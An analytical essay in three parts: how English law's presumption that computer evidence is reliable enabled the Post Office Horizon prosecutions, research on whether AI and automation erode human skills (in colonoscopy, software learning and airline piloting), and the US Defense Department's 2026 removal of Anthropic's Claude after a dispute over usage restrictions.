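English law made Horizon's figures very hard to challenge. Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a court to admit a computer record only if the party relying on it proved that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. The courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

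The old rule had drawbacks. Almost every prosecution now involves a computer record, such as a phone bill or a breath test, and demanding proof about each machine takes time and gives defence lawyers technical points to argue. The Post Office was among those who wanted the change, and Computer Weekly's *Government has no plans to review controversial court rules on computer evidence* reports that it told the consultation section 69 was "somewhat onerous". The repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began.

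In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that subpostmasters could not do this in practice because they could not see the effects of bugs and had no means of examining the system. The Post Office knew about bugs that an operator would not notice and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The article also sets out the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the presumption comes from the false beliefs that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most result from what the operator typed in.

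A system can also be reliable in general and still be poor evidence in a particular case. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and the software is right 99.99% of the time, producing a false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. The branches complete 144,000 balances a year, so about 14 managers a year face a false shortfall, and over 15 years the number passes 200. The Post Office prosecuted only where there was a shortfall, so a court needed to know what share of shortfalls came from bugs, which it could not learn from the Post Office's favoured description of Horizon as "robust".

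### The Post Office's long defence

Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office kept bringing prosecutions until 2015. That year it also dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to investigate the complaints, and closed its mediation scheme. When 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court, it spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

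The judge, Peter Fraser, gave two main judgments in 2019. In March he ruled on the contracts, holding that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith and could not simply treat a shortfall in Horizon as a debt. The Post Office responded by asking him, unsuccessfully, to step down for bias. In December he ruled on the software, finding that Horizon had contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that they had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He thought the version that branches had used since 2017 was much better.

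These rulings did not clear anyone's name, because each convicted person had to appeal separately. By 2022, courts had overturned 73 of more than 750 convictions. In January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* caused a public outcry, and by the end of May Parliament had passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed the remaining convictions in bulk. Parliament had never before overturned court verdicts on this scale. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people too, but judged this preferable to years of separate appeals.

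The Act quashed the convictions automatically, but officials still had to find the people affected. By 23 October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases, identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed and written to 574 of them, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026).

The Act does not cover convictions based on the software that branches used before Horizon. In May 2026 the Post Office said it would contest three appeals in such cases, two of them involving a program called Capture. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that legislation should overturn these convictions too. He defended the apparent contradiction by citing the Post Office's legal duties as the original prosecutor. A member of the government's compensation advisory board called this explanation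 "unconvincing" in Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

### The presumption after the scandal

The legal rule has outlasted the prosecutions. In 2022 a justice minister said that the government had no plans to review it, because it had wide application and a defendant could rebut it. By January 2025 a new government was asking for expert views on it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledged that the principles behind the rule were more than two decades old. The main difficulty is deciding which kinds of computer evidence a change should cover. The ministry suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates, according to Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*.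 A text message records what a person wrote, while a Horizon shortfall existed only as the result of a calculation.

In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to a bill on victims and courts that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software behind their evidence were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The next day Baroness Brinton told the House that everyone in the debate, including the minister, had agreed that the presumption that computer evidence is reliable must change (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 12th February 2026*). The presumption was still in place when peers returned to the subject on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for subpostmasters for many years, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but said the outcome left in place "the absurdity"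 of treating computer evidence as reliable when people know that it often is not (Parallel Parliament).

This delay is different from the Post Office's defence of Horizon, because by 2026 hardly anyone in the debate was defending the presumption. But all prosecutors rely on it, and a replacement has to work for every machine that produces evidence. To repeal section 69, Parliament had only needed to delete a rule.

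### Horizon in late 2026

The Post Office has said it wants to leave both Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as possible. It first tried to build its own replacement, NBIT, but abandoned the project as the cost and complexity grew. In November 2025 it extended Fujitsu's contract for a year, to 31 March 2027, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. The extension cost £47 million. The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* quotes a government spokesperson who blamed the continued use of Horizon on "past under-investment, which can't be rectified overnight". The same article cites a BBC report in which unnamed sources said Fujitsu might stay until 2028.

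In May 2026 the Post Office chose two companies to take over:

- Accenture won a contract worth £322.8 million to run Horizon in Fujitsu's place. By the end of June the Post Office had signed it.
- OneView Commerce, an American retail specialist, won one worth £169.2 million to supply the new software for branch counters. The Post Office postponed the signing three times, the last time to 8 July at the earliest.

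LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reported that nothing would change in branches at first and that Fujitsu would keep supporting the work until its formal exit. The Post Office's chief technology officer told Computer Weekly that he expected the exit eight to twelve months after both contracts were signed, and Horizon to be gone completely by 2030, according to a translated report by the Arabic-language Alteef news network. If the second contract was signed in July, Fujitsu would leave between March and July 2027, so even a small delay would push the exit past the end of its current contract.

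Fujitsu has earned more than £2.5 billion from Horizon. By July 2026 the government had paid about £1.5 billion in redress, while Fujitsu had paid subpostmasters nothing directly and was still discussing a contribution, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. The government says the size of the contribution depends on the second report of the public inquiry into the scandal (Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* (2026)). On 30 November police said their criminal investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

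### Defending a system and depending on it

Australian officials defended Robodebt as stubbornly as the Post Office defended Horizon, but very little depended on Robodebt. Benefits went out every fortnight whether or not the department chased old debts. Once the government was no longer willing to defend the scheme, it could end it by stopping the demands, and it did so about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice. Repaying people took much longer, but the government did not have to build anything before it could stop the harm.

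A post office cannot open without a way to record sales, pensions and bank deposits. When the High Court condemned Horizon in December 2019, the Post Office had no other system to switch to. If the chief technology officer is right about 2030, removing Horizon will have taken more than ten years from that judgment. Nearly all of the cost of reversing the decision comes from replacing the system. The two new contracts total £492 million, most of which pays Accenture to run the old system in the meantime.

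Branches needed Horizon to keep their accounts, but the Post Office did not have to use its figures as proof of who owed money. It could have kept the software running and investigated each shortfall before blaming anyone, and in 2015 it stopped prosecuting without replacing any terminals. Horizon's authority to decide guilt and debt was therefore nearly as easy to withdraw as Robodebt. The Post Office left that authority in place for 15 years because it chose to defend the figures.

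The two problems probably made each other worse. If Horizon's figures were wrong in one branch, they might be wrong in all of them, and the Post Office's own accounts rested on the same data, so it had a strong motive to deny the first fault. While it insisted the system was sound, it would have had trouble justifying the cost of a new one, which may help explain the "under-investment" that the government now regrets.

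Under the new arrangements, the Post Office will move from one supplier to others. It no longer insists on software made to its own specifications and will buy a standard product, which other retailers can use and other firms may be able to maintain. The contract with OneView Commerce will run for at least ten years.

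## What happens to human skill when AI does the work

The Post Office could not drop Horizon after the High Court's ruling because it had no other software. An organisation can also become dependent on a system because its staff have forgotten how to do the work, or never learned. Psychologists described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits in the early 1980s. Researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who use AI, and their results conflict.

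### The operator who has to take over

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to a person. In a plant that normally runs itself, operators watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. They therefore handle the rarest and hardest situations, but no longer do the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

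Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran operator who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when a plant's controller fails and he has to bring the pressure down by hand. A practised operator would do it smoothly with a few adjustments, but the veteran may overshoot and send the pressure up and down around the target. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own last correction.

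Bainbridge argues that the skill of finding a fault's cause also fades. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to see how the plant was behaving, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

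Watching the controls is no easier, because experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

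Bainbridge also reported a concern that later generations of operators would lack the experience of running a plant by hand, which operators of the first automated plants had. She cited studies on attention and manual control, but this concern was still a prediction.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

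Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that randomly switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study covered 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

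| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

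The doctors had been in medicine for an average of nearly 28 years, so it seems unlikely that within three months they forgot what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when they were using AI. If the cause is a lapse in attention, doctors might recover soon after a hospital removes the system for good, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to restore.

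### Why the Polish result is uncertain

The trial randomized which days had AI, but not which doctors were exposed to it. All 19 doctors started using AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group who never used it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of patients aged 60 or over had fallen by 10 percentage points, the detection rate would have dropped by about 2 points even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

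After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once AI had been introduced. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women's decline accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply had a lucky first three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

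In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the interpretation. They argued that doctors with a reliable aid may shift effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They called this skill reallocation and considered it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they would need without the AI. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

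### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

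| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

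The Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced group was still learning, and its last phase came on average 17 months after its first, long enough for improvement from ordinary practice to hide a loss.

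A Japanese study of examinations from 2021 to 2023 had the same difficulty with time. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the study's team, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that the team saw no evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence for a lasting loss among experienced doctors is therefore weak, and no study has yet followed doctors who have used AI for most of their careers.

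### Skills that people never acquire

Experiments with beginners can isolate the cause better, because researchers can randomly choose who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. All of them completed two coding tasks, half with access to an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

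Engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* suggests that working through them helped the engineers learn.

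Engineers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The trial also tested people right after a short task, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up in a month of normal work. Anthropic, which ran the trial, sells AI coding tools and had no obvious interest in this result.

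*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, people chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

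A person who has lost a skill can probably recover it faster than a beginner can learn it, so the skill becomes harder for an organization to recover as its trained staff retire. Suppose a benefits office has 40 officials who learned to decide claims by hand, and four retire each year. If their replacements have always had a program to do it, after five years half the staff will never have decided a claim unaided, and after ten years this will be true of everyone. The office will then have lost the skill, even if no official ever forgot it, and will have nobody left to teach it.

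### Pilots with the automation off

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, switching off the automation in stages. First, the pilots flew by hand without the autopilot but still followed the computer's steering instructions. Then they lost those instructions and had to work from the instruments. Finally, with all the automation off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

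The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental work, such as knowing their position without a map display (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015). Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work" and that the pilots' problems with it worried his team. How well pilots keep these skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation.

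This result only partly matches Bainbridge's prediction that both kinds of skill would fade, because the pilots' handling of the aircraft had mostly lasted. But the study tested only sixteen pilots, and comparing levels of automation does not show how well the same people flew years earlier. Budzyń and his co-authors, by contrast, cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation reduces pilots' manual skills.

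Regulators require some practice, but they tend to specify tasks instead of hours. Under American rules, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in a simulator to fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand. Navigating with the map display off is closer to the skill that had weakened in Casner's test, and a pilot could meet the 90-day rule without doing it.

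### A fallback that nobody measures

The fall in Poland was noticed only because the AI was being switched off on random days for a trial. An organisation that uses its system every day has no record of how well its staff would do without it. Giving up the system can therefore become harder for years without this appearing in any report.

Even a test with the system off can mislead if the organisation has no earlier results to compare it with. Suppose a Polish hospital manager had asked in March 2022 whether to keep the AI. That winter's rates were 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so removing it would seem to lower the rate by 2.9 points. But the doctors had managed 28.4% before the AI arrived. If the AI caused their decline, the manager would be crediting it for offsetting part of a loss it had created. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same doubt about randomised trials in which the doctors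 working without AI use it on other days. An organisation can avoid this problem by measuring its staff's performance before it installs the system.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds a similar gap in measurement across the economy. Data from AI products cover huge numbers of people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled experiments can detect learning but involve too few people. The paper argues that nobody can yet measure whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and it does not claim that this is already happening.

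Output alone does not show whether someone is losing skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same work with AI even though one has been learning from it and the other has let it replace practice. Its results are consistent with the idea that performance in contests that ban AI can reveal the difference. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately.

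### What practice costs and preserves

When doctors work without AI to maintain their skills, their patients may get worse care. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the AI caused that whole difference, a hospital that switched it off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations would miss polyps in about eight more patients. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so switching it off for them would harm patients little, if at all.

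In an office, keeping people in practice mainly takes staff time. Suppose a program handles 10,000 claims a month, each of which would take an official half an hour. Deciding 5% of them by hand takes 250 hours, or two full-time officials at 125 hours each. Taking back all the claims would require 40 officials. If two specialists do all the practice, the office keeps the knowledge but would still have to recruit and train 38 more people to take the work back. If 40 people share the practice, each spends about six hours a month on claims, and the office needs other work for them the rest of the time.

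Simulators can replace some of this practice. Bainbridge's first suggestion is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, with simulators as the alternative. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a crude simulator, but to learn fast and accurate reactions they need a realistic one, which is expensive. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. She argues that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

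It is unclear how much practice is enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI off, but the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of the examinations in the study without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI was the cause, unaided work alone did not protect them. Bainbridge's account suggests this is because people keep this kind of knowledge by seeing the results of what they do, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it. Running the AI over a recording afterwards and showing doctors what they missed might preserve more of their skill than only switching it off.

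## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered its armed forces to stop using Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. Many of their staff relied on Claude and wanted to keep it. Just over seven months later, the Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department had the president's backing, and nobody disputed its right to change supplier, so the case gives a fair idea of how fast a determined principal can remove a system that its users like. It is much weaker evidence about whether the military could manage without AI, because other companies' models took over Claude's work.

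### Claude's work for the military

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At the height of the dispute, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

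Much of Claude's work for the Pentagon passed through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that the technology company Palantir operates for the department. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, which relies largely on unnamed former officials and contractors, analysts used Maven to find and organise material such as satellite images and drone footage, which then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. A person who had watched Palantir demonstrate the technology said officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

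An unnamed source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and relevant facts (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software. They used Claude to build workflows that automated series of tasks, and agents that searched large datasets.

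None of these jobs amounts to deciding whom to attack. But a commander who reads a one-page brief sees only what the software and its users selected, so the software may have some authority over a strike that a person formally approves. It is unclear how closely people checked its work. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a think tank, told CBS News that in the war with Iran the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human "still in the loop". He did not say how many people reviewed the targets. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could give each target about 14 minutes of one person's time, and a hundred could give it nearly two and a half hours. Montgomery was also describing AI in general, so his figures do not show how far Claude shaped the strikes.

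### The dispute over limits

Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The department said it wanted neither of these things. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department had no wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025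 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception, though officers in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for a company to answer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing rules. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

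The two restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the department had installed. The department at first claimed that the company might disable Claude during a war, but its lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. The dispute was therefore about who should set the limits on what was delegated to Claude. The department wanted to be free to use AI for more tasks, and neither side proposed returning Claude's existing work to people.

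### The orders to stop

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the product is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

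Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave those that already depended on it, like the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Hegseth formally designated the company in a letter dated 3 March, which Anthropic received on 4 March. The California court had a copy of the letter. An appeals court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also gives 3 March. Press reports disagree about the date, and CBS News placed the designation on 5 March.

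The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then told senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. CBS News, which obtained her memo, dates it 6 March, while the court dates it 5 March, so the deadline was 1 or 2 September. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors had to stop using the products on defence work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for "mission-critical" activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Like a sunset clause, this rule required the people who wanted to continue the arrangement to justify it.

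Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. Removing a chatbot from a website takes little time if no other system depends on it.

### What slowed the removal

Most of the evidence about delays inside the military comes from anonymous sources. The first four accounts below are from a Reuters report that Military Times carried in March, and the last two are from the BBC's October report.

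| Obstacle | Who described it |
|---|---|
| Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security |
| Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code | Two unnamed people |
| Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows | An unnamed Pentagon technologist |
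| An agency planned to delay because it expected a settlement | An unnamed chief information officer at a federal agency |
| The military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September | Several unnamed people |
| Claude's deep integration into Maven made quick removal difficult | Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official |

The technical obstacles arise because organisations build their systems around a model. A workflow may depend on Claude answering a particular prompt in a particular format, and another model may answer it differently. Developers then have to rewrite the prompts and retest the whole series of tasks. One of the Reuters sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A new system on a classified network also needs official approval, and Saunders's estimate was for that step.

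Users also had reasons to resist. One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These users had an interest in keeping Claude, though they resembled Olson's farm lobby only loosely. They didn't need a lobbyist, because they could delay the change by doing their part of it slowly. Hegseth could order the removal, but the people who built the workflows knew which ones would break and how long repairs should take.

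For an office that expected a change of policy, delay could be the sensible choice. Suppose that moving to a new model costs 100 if the office starts at once and 130 if it has to rush at the end. If it sees a 40% chance that the government will reverse the order first, waiting costs it on average

0.6 × 130 = 78.

With these figures, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a reversal is above about 23%. Officials gave these offices several reasons to doubt the deadline. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration still did not fully agree about the company. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House later that month and praised him.

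The war made the change riskier, because a faulty replacement could mislead analysts while they were choosing targets. It probably also made the tool they already knew more valuable. But the order and the war came a day apart, so nobody can say how much faster the department would have moved in peacetime.

### The department's account

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the migration had "been great". He said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of the Maven work "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

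On 5 October, about five weeks after Davies's deadline, a department official told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department did not explain the delay. The removal took longer than Hegseth had ordered but less time than Saunders had thought certification alone might need. It may have taken less time partly because the department had already begun arranging alternatives. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that it had agreed to use Grok on classified systems before the order, and that by 1 May it had agreements for such systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies.

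The BBC had asked for the statement after several people said that Claude was still widely used. They said the department had used it as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Their accounts and Michael's could both be true if most of the unfinished tenth lay outside Maven, but Kahn blamed Maven for the delay. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Michael was defending his department's policy and some users wanted to keep the tool.

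In April, while the Defense Department was removing Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding weaknesses in software. In an interview on 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out its supply chain and the tasks that Anthropic refuses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the exchange. Michael's answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for some other use, although a live interview is weak evidence that any continued.

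### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

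The other law covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. The majority also thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had led to the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges cited times when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

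Neither court required the department to keep Claude. When Lin first suspended the orders in March, she left the department free to move to other suppliers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage military technology during a war. The litigation may have encouraged users to wait, but it did not legally prevent the department from finishing the removal.

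On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to do so because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. A victory would help Anthropic sell to defence contractors, but the department could still choose not to buy from it.

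### New suppliers for the same work

The department changed suppliers but continued to delegate the work to AI. Michael said that Maven's users had switched from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, and the BBC's sources also said that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely. Commanders who had received briefs that analysts prepared with Claude could now receive briefs prepared with another model.

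Only one small case of work returning to people has been reported. In March an unnamed official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful. The change came before most of the new agreements, so it may have lasted only until a replacement arrived. It shows that some staff could still do these tasks, at least slowly. None of the accounts describes people taking back the search for targets or the summarising of intelligence.

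Returning that work to human analysts would have been a much larger task. Montgomery said that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. If one analyst needs two days to prepare a target without AI, preparing a thousand targets a day would take 2,000 analysts on duty every day. The military would have had to find and train them or strike fewer targets. Hegseth's six months would probably not have been enough to find and train that many analysts, and he had little reason to strike fewer targets during a war.

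Changing suppliers gave the department more control in one respect, because it no longer had to accept Anthropic's two contractual prohibitions. But it still depends on models that outside companies train. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a concern about what a supplier builds into its system also applies to the replacements.

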